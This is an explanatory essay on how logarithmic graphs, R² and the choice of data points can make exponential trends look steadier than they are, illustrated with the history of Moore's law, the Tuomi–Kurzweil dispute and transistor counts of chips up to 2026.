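# Exponential trends in computing and other growing quantities: well supported or cherry-picked?

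## How exponential growth looks on a logarithmic graph, and what can go wrong

Exponential growth is growth by the same percentage in each equal period. Savings at a fixed rate of interest grow this way, and so do bacteria in a dish until they run short of food. Because the percentage is constant, so is the doubling time, which is how long the quantity takes to double. A few human creations have kept close to this pattern for decades, and the best known is the computer chip. Gordon Moore, a founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors (tiny electronic switches) on a chip would double every two years, a pattern engineers came to call Moore's law. Forecasters have since drawn similar graphs of computing power per dollar, world population, share prices, the computing power used to train AI models and the length of the tasks those models can complete.

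Forecasters use a simple method to extend exponential trends. They plot the quantity on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight line, check that the points fall near a line, and extend it. Critics answer that such graphs hide irregular progress, that their makers chose the points to fit, and that the same method applied to a stock index would persuade nobody. Arithmetic can settle the complaints about the scale, but the complaint about chosen points is harder to settle because it depends on how each dataset was compiled.

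### Doubling times and straight lines

If a quantity starts at y₀ and grows by a fraction g each year, then after t years it stands at

y = y₀ × (1 + g)^t

and its doubling time is log 2 / log(1 + g) years. Growth of 41% a year means a doubling every two years. Growth of 7% means one about every ten.

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiples. The distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100, because both are a factor of ten, or one order of magnitude. The table shows a quantity that doubles every two years for forty years, with each value's height on an ordinary (linear) axis and on a logarithmic one.

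| Year | Value | Height on a linear axis | Height on a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0001% | 0% |
| 10 | 32 | 0.003% | 25% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 30 | 32,768 | 3% | 75% |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 100% | 100% |

On the linear axis, the first thirty years lie in the bottom 3% of the graph, so nobody could tell by eye whether growth in those years was steady. On the logarithmic axis, each decade adds a quarter of the height.

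Taking logarithms of the formula above gives log y = log y₀ + t × log(1 + g), which is a straight line in t whose slope depends only on the growth rate. JMU's *Logarithm applications*, a page of university course notes, gives the converse: if the points form a straight line when only the vertical axis is logarithmic, the quantity must be growing (or shrinking) exponentially. An economy that grows from 100 to 102 climbs the same distance on the graph as one that grows from 1,000 to 1,020, so, as MeasuringWorth, a website of historical economic data, points out, a reader can see directly how a growth rate changes over time. If the growth rate is rising, which is called superexponential growth, the line bends upward. It bends downward when the growth rate is falling, even if the quantity still adds more each year than it did the year before.

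The logarithmic scale is therefore the right one for comparing growth rates. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, give the example of the first COVID-19 outbreaks in Italy and the United Kingdom. The early British outbreak could easily be missed on a linear axis tall enough for the Italian cases, but a logarithmic axis showed the two following similar paths, one behind the other. The economist Irving Fisher wrote of the scale in 1917, "When one is once accustomed to it, it never misleads." Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) quote this line in *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*, but disagree with it.

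### How small a ten-year stall looks

A logarithmic graph can make a large shortfall look small. A quantity that rises by 15 orders of magnitude in a century doubles about every two years. If it stalls for ten years and then resumes its old pace, it stays 1.5 orders of magnitude below the old line from then on, at about a thirtieth of the level that line predicted. On the graph, that gap is a tenth of the height. A shortfall by a factor of two takes up 2% of the height, about the thickness of a large dot.

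A careful reader will still notice ten flat years if the graph has a point for every year, but graphs that cover a century seldom have that many points. With one point every three or four years, and a scatter of an order of magnitude around the line, the ten flat years appear as about three points somewhat below the line, where several other points also lie.

The same stall would be obvious on a graph of only twenty years, because it would remove half of the total rise. Which graph is fairer depends on the claim. Over the century, ten lost years lengthen the average doubling time only from 2.0 to 2.2 years, so the long graph still supports the claim that the quantity grew enormously at a roughly steady average rate. But the stall also shows that a ten-year forecast can be wrong by a factor of 30, and the long graph makes such forecasts look more precise than they are.

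### Why a long series gets a high R²

Forecasters often back up the visual impression with R², the share of the variation in the data that a fitted line accounts for, from 0 to 1. On a long series, R² is not much of an independent check, because it mostly reflects what is already visible on the graph.

Suppose that the points sit at evenly spaced dates and that the trend climbs L orders of magnitude from first to last. The heights of the trend line at those dates then spread evenly over a range of length L, and the variance of an even spread over such a range is L²/12. Suppose also that the points deviate from the line by a typical amount s, again in orders of magnitude, and that the deviations have nothing to do with the date. They add a variance of s². The line accounts for the first part and not for the second, so

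R² ≈ (L²/12) / (L²/12 + s²)

If s is 1, a typical point misses the line by a factor of ten. For a rise of 15 orders of magnitude, L²/12 is 18.75 and R² is about 0.95. For a rise of 3 orders, L²/12 is 0.75 and R² is only about 0.43, even though the individual predictions are equally accurate. To reach an R² of 0.95, the series with the smaller rise would need a typical error of a factor of about 1.6 instead of ten.

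Dividing through by L²/12 turns the formula into 1 / (1 + 12(s/L)²), which depends only on s/L, the scatter as a fraction of the graph's height. Adding fifty earlier years makes the graph taller, so it raises R² without moving any point closer to the line.

A high R² also does not show that the points lie on a straight line. If a quantity's growth rate climbs steadily from zero, its logarithm rises with the square of time, and its growth is never exponential. A straight line fitted to its logarithm still has an R² of 15/16, or about 0.94. If the total rise is 15 orders of magnitude, that line misses the final point by 2.5 orders, a factor of about 300, and its slope is half the growth rate that the quantity has reached by then. R² does not measure the size of the latest errors or whether they all fall on the same side of the line, and a forecaster needs to know both.

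### What readers get wrong, and what they get right

Psychologists, statisticians and ecologists have tested how people read logarithmic graphs, many of them during the COVID-19 pandemic, when newspapers printed such graphs daily. Their results seem at first to conflict.

Even scientists often misread sizes and differences on a logarithmic axis. For *Logarithmic scales in ecological data presentation may cause misinterpretation*, Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2018) surveyed members of the Ecological Society of America, who were randomly shown graphs with linear or logarithmic axes. Of the 988 responses, 93% were correct for the linear graphs on the overall measure, compared with 56% for the logarithmic ones. Menge, MacPherson and colleagues (2017) reported results for individual questions in a conference abstract, *Log(arithms) are confusing, but we consume them like a band of beavers*.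 On either scale, nearly everyone could tell whether an animal population rose or fell with distance from the edge of its habitat. When asked whether it changed at an accelerating, constant or decelerating pace, 91% answered correctly on the linear scale and 30% on the logarithmic. The logarithmic graphs in the 2018 comparison used logarithmic scales on both axes, where a straight line does not represent exponential growth, so the exact percentages do not carry over to graphs against time.

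*The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences* (Romano, Sotis and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger experiment that did use time. In April 2020, 2,074 US residents saw the count of American COVID-19 deaths plotted on either a linear or a logarithmic scale. They had to say whether deaths had increased more between 31 March and 6 April or between 6 and 12 April. With the linear scale, 84% answered correctly, compared with 41% with the logarithmic scale. For an invented disease, which participants could not have known about from the news, the paper's regression estimates imply a wider gap, about 92% against 10%. Both groups were about equally confident.

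A reader commented under the article by Romano and colleagues that the questions favoured the linear graph because they asked about absolute increases over a week. The reader also objected that the logarithmic graph had no marks between 10,000 and 100,000. Romano and colleagues acknowledged that other questions or a better graph might change the result. The objection is a good one, but a logarithmic scale still doesn't suit every purpose, because people often want to know absolute amounts.

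People can misread a logarithmic axis by treating the space between two labelled marks as if it were linear, as they did in studies reviewed by Batziakoudi, Rey and colleagues in *Lost in Magnitudes* (2024). The point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic axis is about 316, but most people first guess a value near 500. In an experiment at two universities in Vilnius, reported in *Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), only 42% of students answered this question correctly on the logarithmic scale, compared with 86% on the linear scale. Computer science students did no better than students of foreign languages.

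For forecasting, though, the evidence tends to favor logarithmic graphs. Hutzler and colleagues showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an invented epidemic and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. People guessed too low, most of all on a linear axis that extended far above the data. On a logarithmic axis, guesses were much closer for the slower-growing outbreaks, and the range of the axis made no difference. Hutzler's team had explained both scales beforehand, which probably helped. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and also found that they underestimated exponential growth when the points were noisy, and that a logarithmic axis reduced the error.

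Two pandemic experiments seem to contradict this. In Romano and colleagues' experiment, people shown a logarithmic graph predicted 71,250 deaths for a week later, and those shown a linear graph predicted 63,429. The true figure was 54,256. Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, had 266 online workers predict real case counts up to ten days ahead and 403 others predict those of an invented outbreak. In both groups, errors were larger on the logarithmic scale. But the evidence is weaker than the title suggests, because the scale made no significant difference in the analysis they had registered in advance. The effect appeared only after they changed how they handled outliers and which statistical model they used. Most predictions were too low on both scales (77% for the real counts and 72% for the invented ones). Romano and colleagues also cite a Canadian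 study that found no effect of the scale.

The Vilnius experiment partly reconciles these results, because the same students did both kinds of task. When asked which of two other countries' paths a young outbreak would follow, 96% chose correctly on the logarithmic scale and 60% on the linear scale. When asked for a number, they went too low on the linear scale and too high on the logarithmic scale. So people see the shape of the growth better on a logarithmic axis but make mistakes when they convert a height back into a quantity. Robinson's 2022 dissertation, *Human Perception of Exponentially Increasing Data Displayed on a Log Scale*, similarly found that the logarithmic scale improved forecasts of fast growth but worsened estimates of large values.

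Another experiment bears on whether logarithmic scales hide changes in growth rate. In *Perception and Cognitive Implications of Logarithmic Scales for Exponentially Increasing Data*, Robinson, Howard and VanderPlas (2024) asked 311 people to pick the odd one out from sets of twenty small graphs. The odd graph differed only in how sharply its points curved. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time on logarithmic axes and 47% of the time on linear ones. On either scale, they found a curve among near-straight lines more easily than a near-straight line among curves. This is mildly reassuring for forecasters who use logarithmic graphs, because a change in the rate of exponential growth appears there as a bend in a straight line.

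These reassuring results come from graphs with limited ranges. The curves in that experiment spanned one order of magnitude, the American death count spanned fewer than five, and none of these studies tested a graph spanning fifteen. If readers already misjudge the distance between 100 and 1,000, there is little reason to expect them to recognize that a tenth of such a graph's height represents a factor of about thirty. A logarithmic scale can also mislead readers when it doesn't suit the question. In a reader experiment in *ChartAttack* (2026), inappropriate logarithmic scales cut the odds of a correct answer by 88%, as much as the cruder trick of using two different vertical axes.

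### Ways to choose the points

The discussion so far has assumed that the points on the graph were chosen fairly. But whoever draws the graph has considerable freedom in choosing them, and can pick misleading ones without meaning to deceive.

- Keep only the points near the line. Suppose that the deviations follow a bell curve with s = 1, and that the author drops every point more than half an order of magnitude from the line as "unrepresentative". About 38% of the points survive. Their scatter is only 0.28, and on a series that rises 3 orders of magnitude R² jumps from 0.43 to 0.90. The slope hardly moves, so this kind of selection makes growth look more regular without making it look faster.
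- Keep only the record-holders. A data series that retains the best or largest example at each date, a frontier series, can never fall.
- Choose the start and end dates. Let the true trend be a doubling every two years, with points that can lie a factor of three above or below it. A ten-year window that opens on a low point and closes on a high one gives a doubling time of 1.2 years. Over a century the same trick gets only as far as 1.9, which is a real advantage of long series.
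- Choose the date given to each point. A machine has a date of announcement, of first operation and of first sale, and an invention may have half a dozen. At a doubling every two years, moving a point by five years shifts its position relative to the line by a factor of more than five.
- Change the quantity measured. When one measure flattens, another that still rises may be available. Smaller decisions matter too: with inflation at 3% a year, correcting prices for it or not alters a century's total by a factor of 19.

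Selection can also happen in the choice of what to graph. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) compares three sources of electricity. The price of coal, adjusted for inflation, has varied within a factor of about three for 150 years with no trend. The cost of nuclear power has roughly doubled or tripled. The price of solar modules fell by a factor of about 2,330 between 1956 and 2013. An article about exponential progress is likely to start with solar modules. Studying only the cases that lasted or succeeded is called survivorship bias, and a perfect fit to one of those cases doesn't remove the bias.

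Records deserve a closer look, because they can manufacture a trend out of nothing. Draw numbers at random, one after another, from a distribution that never changes. The first is a record by default. The second beats it with probability 1/2. The third beats both with probability 1/3, since each of the three is equally likely to be the largest, and in general the nth draw sets a record with probability 1/n. The expected number of records in 100 tries is therefore

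1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 5.2

A graph of those five or so points rises from left to right, although nothing has improved. If the number of tries per year is fixed, records soon become rare and the graph flattens, which reveals the lack of improvement. But the number of tries often grows as well. Suppose that one try in ten exceeds 10, one in a hundred exceeds 100, and so on. The best of n tries is then typically around n, so if the number of tries doubles every two years, the record does too. The records then form a straight line on a logarithmic graph, even though the typical try is no better at the end than at the beginning.

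A frontier series is still a valid measure of what the best available machine can do, whether the records came from better engineering or from more attempts. But it does not measure typical progress, and its trend may not continue after the number of attempts stops growing.

Most of these choices can be innocent. A reader can test a graph by checking whether its author stated a rule for including points that someone else could apply without having seen the line, and how the graph changes when someone else applies that rule to more data.

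### Two models of a trend, and a way to test them

Forecasting from a straight line through past points requires an assumption about deviations from the line. Two assumptions are common, and they give very different forecasts after a decade of below-trend growth. Farmer and Lafond write out both, where y now stands for the logarithm of the quantity, μ is the average yearly change in y, and a random shock represents everything else.

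In the fixed trend line, a quantity returns to the same line after every deviation:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

Here e(t) is this year's shock, and next year a new one replaces it. In the random walk with drift, the quantity starts each year from wherever it happens to be:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Applying that rule every year gives y(t) = y(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t). The only difference from the fixed line is that all past shocks stay in the sum, so each one moves the path permanently.

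If the fixed line is right, the quantity that stalled for ten years and fell behind by a factor of 30 should catch up almost at once, by growing thirtyfold. A random walk instead implies that growth will resume from the present level, with no expected recovery of the lost ground. It also implies that forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach, even if the average growth rate is known exactly, because more shocks accumulate. Under the fixed line, with a known slope, a forecast for thirty years ahead is as accurate as one for next year, which few people would believe about any technology.

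The choice of model also affects which data points matter, because fitting a fixed line uses all of them, while the natural estimate of a random walk's drift, μ, uses only the first and last. That estimate is the average yearly change, which is the last value minus the first, divided by the number of years. A forecaster who uses the random walk therefore has to be especially careful about the start and end dates. A random walk also looks more orderly than it is. A straight line fitted to one with no drift accounts, on average, for a little over 40% of the variation, however long the series.

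You can rarely tell the models apart by looking at the graph. The technology series that Farmer and Lafond collected often have only 15 or 20 points, too few for the standard statistical tests, so Farmer and Lafond compared the models' forecasts instead. They found that the random walk did better on average, especially over short periods.

Farmer and Lafond did this with a backtest. They picked a year, estimated the growth rate using only the data up to then, and compared the resulting forecasts with what followed. They repeated this for different starting years and many series, and used the distribution of errors to derive a formula for how wrong such forecasts tend to be. A backtest is a far more demanding check than R², because R² measures a line's fit to the same data used to estimate it, and that fit can hardly be bad. However, a backtest does not correct for a biased choice of series.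 If it includes only technologies that went on to succeed, optimistic forecasts will look accurate.

Growth that meets a limit poses a harder problem for any such test. "Nothing grows exponentially forever," as the mathematician Cook (2025) puts it in *Trying to fit exponential data*, and the simplest way for it to slow down is to follow a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. If the ceiling is K, the initial growth rate r and the halfway date t₀, its formula is

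y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

with y once more the quantity itself. At any moment the growth rate is r × (1 − y/K), so at 1% of the ceiling the quantity still grows at 99% of its original pace, and at 10% of the ceiling at 90%. Measured against the pure exponential that it started out on, it has by then fallen behind by only a tenth. Even at half the ceiling the shortfall is just a factor of two, which on a graph of 15 orders of magnitude is the thickness of that generous dot.

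Cook warns that fitting a logistic curve to data brings problems of its own, probably because the early points contain almost no information about the ceiling, K. Forecasters usually have to estimate K from something else, such as physics, the size of the market or the amount of money that anyone could spend. Once the slowdown becomes visible, it happens quickly. With an initial doubling time of two years, the quantity passes from 10% to 50% of its ceiling in a little over six years. Ten years after that, it has nearly stopped growing, at 97% of the ceiling, and the extended straight line is too high by a factor of 33. The straight line would still have done very well in a backtest on data that ended at the 10% mark.

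## Moore's law and the count of transistors on a chip

Gordon Moore, who co-founded Intel in 1968, made his first forecast of chip growth in 1965, while directing research at the California chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. The forecast was about the integrated circuit, a single piece of silicon that carries many transistors, resistors and other components.

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, started from manufacturing costs. A simple chip cost about the same to make however many components it held, so each extra component lowered the cost per component. But larger circuits were more likely to contain a flaw, and beyond some size the loss from discarded chips outweighed the saving. In 1965 the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. Moore estimated that this number had doubled roughly every year and saw no reason for the doubling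 to stop for at least ten years. He projected that the number would reach 65,000 by 1975.

### The chips behind the 1965 forecast

Moore's graph has five points, but the article doesn't name the chips. Laws (2019), in *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts*, identified the likely ones from a sketch in Moore's handwriting and a photograph that a colleague, Harry Sello, had prepared for a 1967 talk by Moore. The table uses the component counts in EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices*. The last column starts at 1 in 1959 and doubles every year.

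| Year | Fairchild product | Components | Yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 | 1 |
| 1962 | Logic gate | 7 | 8 |
| 1963 | Half shift register | 18 | 16 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop | 34 | 32 |
| 1965 | Decade counter | 58 | 64 |
| 1966 | Shift register | 125 | 128 |
| 1967 | Gate array | about 264 | 256 |

Every count is within 13% of the line, but the close fit is weak evidence about the industry because Fairchild made all seven products and Sello picked the last two to illustrate the trend. The 1963 entry is an inference, because the chip in the photograph has 33 components but Moore's graph has a point at about 18.

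The article's cost curves point to slower growth. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi, then a researcher at the European Commission, reads them as showing that the cost per component was lowest on chips with about 10 components in 1962 and 50 in 1965, a doubling every 15 or 16 months. Ten more years at that rate would have led to about 11,000 components, a sixth of Moore's forecast.

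### What Moore counted in 1975

Moore (1975) returned to the forecast in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, a paper given at an engineering conference. His latest data point was a new memory chip that stored 16,384 bits. It was a charge-coupled device (CCD), which stores information as packets of electric charge and moves them along the chip. Moore then split the growth since 1959 into its causes. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had made them about 32 times denser, for a combined factor of 640. Matching yearly doubling required another factor of about 100, which he credited to better circuits and devices that wasted less of the surface.

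This last source of growth was running out, because a CCD already packed its parts almost as tightly as possible. Moore expected it to contribute at most another factor of four. Chips could keep getting larger and lines finer at the same rate as before, and those two changes had together multiplied the count by 640 in 16 years, a doubling every 21 months. He therefore predicted that growth would slow to about a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

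The quantity on the graph had also changed, and the series had become a frontier series as defined in the previous section. In 1965 Moore counted the components on the chip with the lowest cost per component. The 1975 graph shows "complex integrated circuits", meaning those near the limit of what manufacturers could then sell. Tuomi notes that by 1979 Moore labelled the curve a limit, and that most of the Intel chips he plotted from 1977 and 1978 lay one to three orders of magnitude below it.

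This affected which chips Moore included. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, notes that the 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968. Moore explained in 1979 that it was hard to find products from those years that came close to the potential limit. According to Mollick, chips from the missing years would have fallen below the line and made it look less regular. This is probably true of most of them, but the 1966 and 1967 products in Sello's photograph lie almost exactly on the line. Robert Noyce, Moore's partner at Intel, reprinted the graph in 1977 in *Science* and *Scientific American*. His caption dropped the word "complex", so readers could easily have taken the points for a representative sample.

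### Whether the forecasts came true

Tuomi's strongest historical objection is about the 1975 chip. Moore's graph shows it with about 32,000 components, but the factors in his calculation, 640 and 100, multiply to 64,000. Tuomi concludes that the 64,000-component chip "strictly speaking did not exist".

The size of the forecast's error depends on what counts as a component. Intel's ordinary memory chip of the same capacity would have had about 16,000 transistors and as many capacitors, or about 33,000 components in all. The Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* likewise gives nine doublings in the decade, one fewer than Moore had forecast. His forecast was therefore too high by a factor of two if capacitors are counted, and by a factor of four if only transistors are. This is a good result for a ten-year forecast of thousandfold growth based on five points, and Mollick calls the forecast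 "quite accurate". But the result is for the most complex chip, while Moore's forecast was about the chip that was cheapest per component. The CCD was probably never the cheapest per component, since Intel stopped making it after a few months.

The 1975 forecast also had the right slope but was too high. Moore had counted on CCD memories to keep growth fast for a few more years, but natural background radiation disturbed them and they failed commercially. Growth therefore slowed almost at once, as Mollick shows. Moore had expected chips with several million components within ten years. In the mid-1980s Intel had just developed a one-megabit memory chip, which had about two million components by the same count. Intel then left the memory-chip market rather than spend $400 million on factories to make the chip.

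### Tuomi's critique

Tuomi argues that Moore's law "never was valid", and that people could believe in it because they kept changing its definition and choosing the evidence. His simplest example is the claim that the number of transistors doubles every 18 months. Moore told an interviewer, "I never said 18 months. I said one year, and then two years." The figure probably came from an Intel colleague who combined Moore's two-year doubling with rising clock speeds to estimate how fast processor performance was growing. Intel's website attributed the 18-month figure to Moore's 1965 article until April 2002. Tuomi also mentions a *Physics Today* article in which a caption implied 18 months but the graph above it showed about 26. Intel's *Press Kit* now gives two years.

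Intel's first processor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and its Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. If the count had doubled every 18 months from 1971, it would have reached about 1.5 billion by 2000. Doubling every two years would have given 52 million, about a quarter too high.

Tuomi next objects that a chip has no single date. A 16-kilobit memory chip was on sale in 1976, but shipments peaked around 1983. At a doubling every two years, moving the chip's date by those seven years changes its position relative to the line by a factor of eleven. Most graphs of Moore's law don't state which date they use, and Tuomi remarks that it is easy to make points line up if you can move them along the time axis.

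The later date, 1983, may be better for Moore's original quantity, because a chip tends to be cheapest when factories make it in large volumes. The count grew from 50 components in 1965 to about 33,000 in 1983, which is a doubling every 23 months. So if Moore had kept to the cheapest chip, he might have found a doubling time of about two years from the start. The estimate is rough, and 1983 is a late date to choose, since Intel had introduced a 64-kilobit chip in 1979.

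Tuomi then plotted the transistor counts of all Intel processors up to the Pentium III and Celeron, including the cheap, mobile and low-power versions that most graphs omit. The count grew at three rates. In the first decade or so, it doubled about every 22 months, though irregularly. After the introduction of the 80386 family, it doubled about every 33 months, and across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II families, it doubled about every 54 months.

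He also objects that the transistors were doing different jobs. From the 80486 onward, Intel put cache memory, a small and fast store of data, on the same chip as the processor. Memory is much denser than processing circuits, so this raised the count quickly. The first 300 MHz Celeron, released in June 1998, had 7.5 million transistors. A version released a couple of months later had 19 million because of its added memory.

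### Kurzweil's reply

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who bases many of his forecasts on exponential trends, replied to Tuomi in 2003. He argued that weaker chips for special markets do not belong on the chart, that the average price of a transistor had fallen steadily, and that Tuomi's own figures still show exponential growth. His straight-line fit to transistor counts had an R² of 0.9873.

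By the formula in the previous section, this R² means that a typical point is off the line by about 3.3% of the graph's height. The counts rise from 2,250 to 42 million transistors, or 4.3 orders of magnitude, so the typical error is about 0.14 orders. A typical chip's transistor count was therefore above or below the line's prediction by a factor of about 1.4. At a doubling every two years, that is equivalent to being about 11 months ahead of or behind the line.

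Tuomi's own fit to Intel's main processors has errors of a similar size. The line was too high by a factor of 1.7 for the Pentium II and too low by a factor of 1.2 for the Pentium 4. For these processors, the two men disagreed mostly about whether such errors are large. They are large for predicting next year's transistor count, but small compared with growth by a factor of 19,000 in 29 years.

Kurzweil is right to exclude the weaker chips if the claim is about the most complex chip available. A stripped-down processor for cheap computers doesn't show how many transistors Intel could put on a chip, and Moore had been using the same rule since 1975. Including every version can also lower the measured growth rate, because versions released years later often had the same count as the original. Tuomi illustrates the 33-month period with an 80386 chip from 1988, which had 275,000 transistors,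 and an 80486 chip from late 1992, which had 1.4 million. Between those dates the count doubled about every two years. But Intel had launched the first 80386, with the same 275,000 transistors, in 1985, and measured from that launch to late 1992, the count doubled every three years.

Tuomi's 54-month rate has a different weakness, because the period it covers ends just before a jump in the transistor count. The Pentium II had about 7.5 million transistors in 1997 and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, largely because Intel had moved more cache onto the chip. From 1971 to 2000, the count doubled every 24.5 months. Tuomi did not use the 54-month rate as a forecast, and it would have been a bad one. A count that doubled every 54 months from the Pentium 4 onward would have reached about 1.7 billion in 2024, when even tablet processors had more than ten times as many transistors.

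Kurzweil only partly answers the objection about whether the figures are exponential. A quantity that doubles every 54 months grows exponentially, at about 17% a year. But people normally take Moore's law to mean a constant doubling time, and three successive rates, each slower than the last, are evidence against that. Kurzweil also described Moore's change from one year to two as the correction of an error. The 1975 paper contradicts him, because Moore still held there that complexity had doubled every year and predicted that its growth would slow for a specific technical reason.

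The price of a transistor is closer to Moore's original subject than the number of transistors on the most complex chip. Kurzweil is right that this price has fallen, but the evidence that it fell at a steady rate is mixed. A price index for memory chips that Tuomi cites fell by 41% a year in 1974–79, 37% in 1980–85 and 19% in 1986–96, so the time it took to halve rose from 16 months to more than three years. The index covers only memory, so it does not refute a claim about the average transistor.

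Two larger datasets help test the dispute because they include more than the leading chips. Mollick plotted the density of 43 memory chips from five generations, from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s, and found a doubling time of 26 months with an R² of 0.76. *Moore's law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), The Stochastic Parrot's machine-run analysis of the microprocessors in Wikipedia's table from 1970 to 2026, found a doubling time of 2.12 years, or about 25 months, with an R² of 0.915. Both doubling times are close to two years, which favors Kurzweil. But the same conversion gives typical errors of a factor of about 2.3 for Mollick's chips and about 5 for Wikipedia's. The line in Kurzweil's chart is therefore smooth because it shows leading processors, and processors in general are much more scattered.

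When the analysis split Wikipedia's chips at the median year, the doubling time rose from 2.08 years in the earlier half to 2.44 in the later half, a difference small enough to be chance. R² fell much more, from 0.88 to 0.35, which *The Stochastic Parrot* attributes to the growing variety of products called microprocessors. But much of that fall would have happened even with no increase in scatter, because transistor counts rose less in the later half. If the split is around 2010, they rose by only about two orders of magnitude, compared with almost six in the earlier half, and that difference alone would have lowered R² to about 0.46.

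### Transistor counts in 2026

Doubling every two years from 2,250 transistors in 1971 would give about 214 billion in 2024 and 427 billion in 2026. Whether chips have kept up depends on which ones you count, and on whether several pieces of silicon joined in one package count as one chip. The largest AI processors are now built this way, from pieces called dies. Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026) gives 336 billion transistors for Rubin, the two-die AI processor that Nvidia presented in January 2026, and 208 billion for its predecessor, Blackwell, which also has two dies.

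Of the other figures in the table, the 2017 count comes from the Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor*. PC Gamer gives the count for Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming processor, and the hardware news site Wccftech gives the count for Vera, Nvidia's server processor. The figure for the M4, which Apple uses in laptops and tablets, comes from Apple.

| Chip | Year | Transistors | Two-year line from 1971 | Share of the line |
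|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentium 4 | 2000 | 42 million | 52 million | 81% |
| Largest chips | 2017 | 30 billion | 19 billion | 159% |
| Apple M4 | 2024 | 28 billion | 214 billion | 13% |
| Blackwell, two dies | 2024 | 208 billion | 214 billion | 97% |
| RTX 5090 | 2025 | 92 billion | 302 billion | 30% |
| Vera | 2026 | 227 billion | 427 billion | 53% |
| Rubin, two dies | 2026 | 336 billion | 427 billion | 79% |
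| Rubin, one die | 2026 | 168 billion | 427 billion | 39% |

Blackwell's transistor count is almost exactly what Moore's revised rate predicts after 53 years, but ordinary processors have fallen well behind. The count doubled about every 31 months from the Pentium 4 to the M4, compared with about every two years from the Pentium 4 to Blackwell. In 1971 one kind of processor could represent the whole industry, whereas a graph of the largest chips now shows products that few people will ever own. Still, even the M4's count implies an average doubling time of only 2.25 years since 1971.

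Counting both of Rubin's dies as one chip changes the definition in a way that helps the trend. Intel sold the Pentium II in a package with separate memory chips, and its usual count of 7.5 million transistors leaves those chips out. Rubin has 168 billion transistors by that convention, not 336 billion. Other definitions give far higher counts. Wccftech reports that the memory attached to each Rubin has another 2.5 trillion transistors. Nvidia's combined Vera Rubin product, with two Rubins, one Vera and their memory, has about six trillion, though PC Gamer objected that this was several chip packages rather than one chip. The whole product has about 35 times as many transistors as one die, which is roughly the increase Moore's law predicts over ten years.

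Manufacturers join dies because the machines that print circuits can cover only a limited area at once. According to PC Gamer, a single die made with Nvidia's previous manufacturing process could hold little more than 100 billion transistors. Moore had considered joining smaller parts in 1965, when he wrote that it might prove cheaper "to build large systems out of smaller functions". But a second die doubles the count without making any transistor smaller or cheaper, so the present trend differs from the one in his article, where more components per chip meant a lower cost for each.

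Transistors are still shrinking, though more slowly. Lee (2026), in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room*, reports that IBM has built a research chip the size of a fingernail with almost 100 billion transistors. Its density is nearly twice that of the chip IBM showed in 2021, so IBM took about five years to double density. According to Moore's 1975 breakdown, finer lines alone had doubled density about every three years. Research chips are an imperfect guide to what factories will sell, and IBM expects this one to take up to five years to reach the market. But if density keeps doubling every five years, the number of transistors per package can keep doubling every two years only if packages contain more and more silicon.

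### Whether the industry made the trend come true

Many engineers and historians have called Moore's law a self-fulfilling prophecy. According to Mollick, firms came to build their production schedules around it because they expected their rivals to keep pace and could not risk falling behind. In *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, the historian Lécuyer (2020) argues that Moore designed the law partly to have this effect. Intel needed the companies that supplied its materials and manufacturing equipment to be ready when it was. So Moore and his associates promoted the law throughout the industry and established the national and international roadmaps, which set the direction and pace of chip development.

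Tuomi disagrees that the law drove the technology. He points out that the 2001 international roadmap defined Moore's law as a doubling every 18 months but based its near-term forecasts for processors on a doubling every three years. The industry was evidently not following a single number. He gives more weight to outside demand, first from calculator makers and later from personal computers and the internet. When demand fell short in 1984 and 1985, Intel closed about a dozen factories.

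The dates also limit how much the prophecy can explain. In an interview that Mollick quotes, Moore said of his 1975 forecast, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it." By then, chips had grown from one component to tens of thousands. The prophecy is a better explanation from about 1980, when manufacturers settled on a few kinds of chip and foreign competition intensified. Mollick finds that the doubling time, after years of repeated revision, then stayed stable for almost two decades. A shared schedule probably helped keep it stable, but the schedule could not make customers buy the chips or remove the physical limits on a single die.

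Companies that plan around a trend have reasons to stay close to it, so the trend may be steadier than the technology alone would make it. In that case, its past regularity depends partly on what those companies were willing to spend. Tuomi notes that the cost of a new chip factory had grown roughly exponentially and reached $2 billion in 2002. Forecasters who extend the trend are therefore also assuming that someone will keep paying for the factories.

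## Kurzweil's chart of a century of computing power per dollar

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) preferred to track price-performance, the amount of computation per second that a fixed sum of money buys, because people buy computers to do calculations and transistors are only a component. This measure captures better computer design as well as smaller transistors, and it also works for machines that had no transistors.

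Kurzweil plotted 49 "famous calculators and computers" from across the twentieth century by the instructions per second each delivered per $1,000 in constant dollars. The machines used five successive technologies: mechanical calculators, relays (switches moved by electromagnets), vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits.

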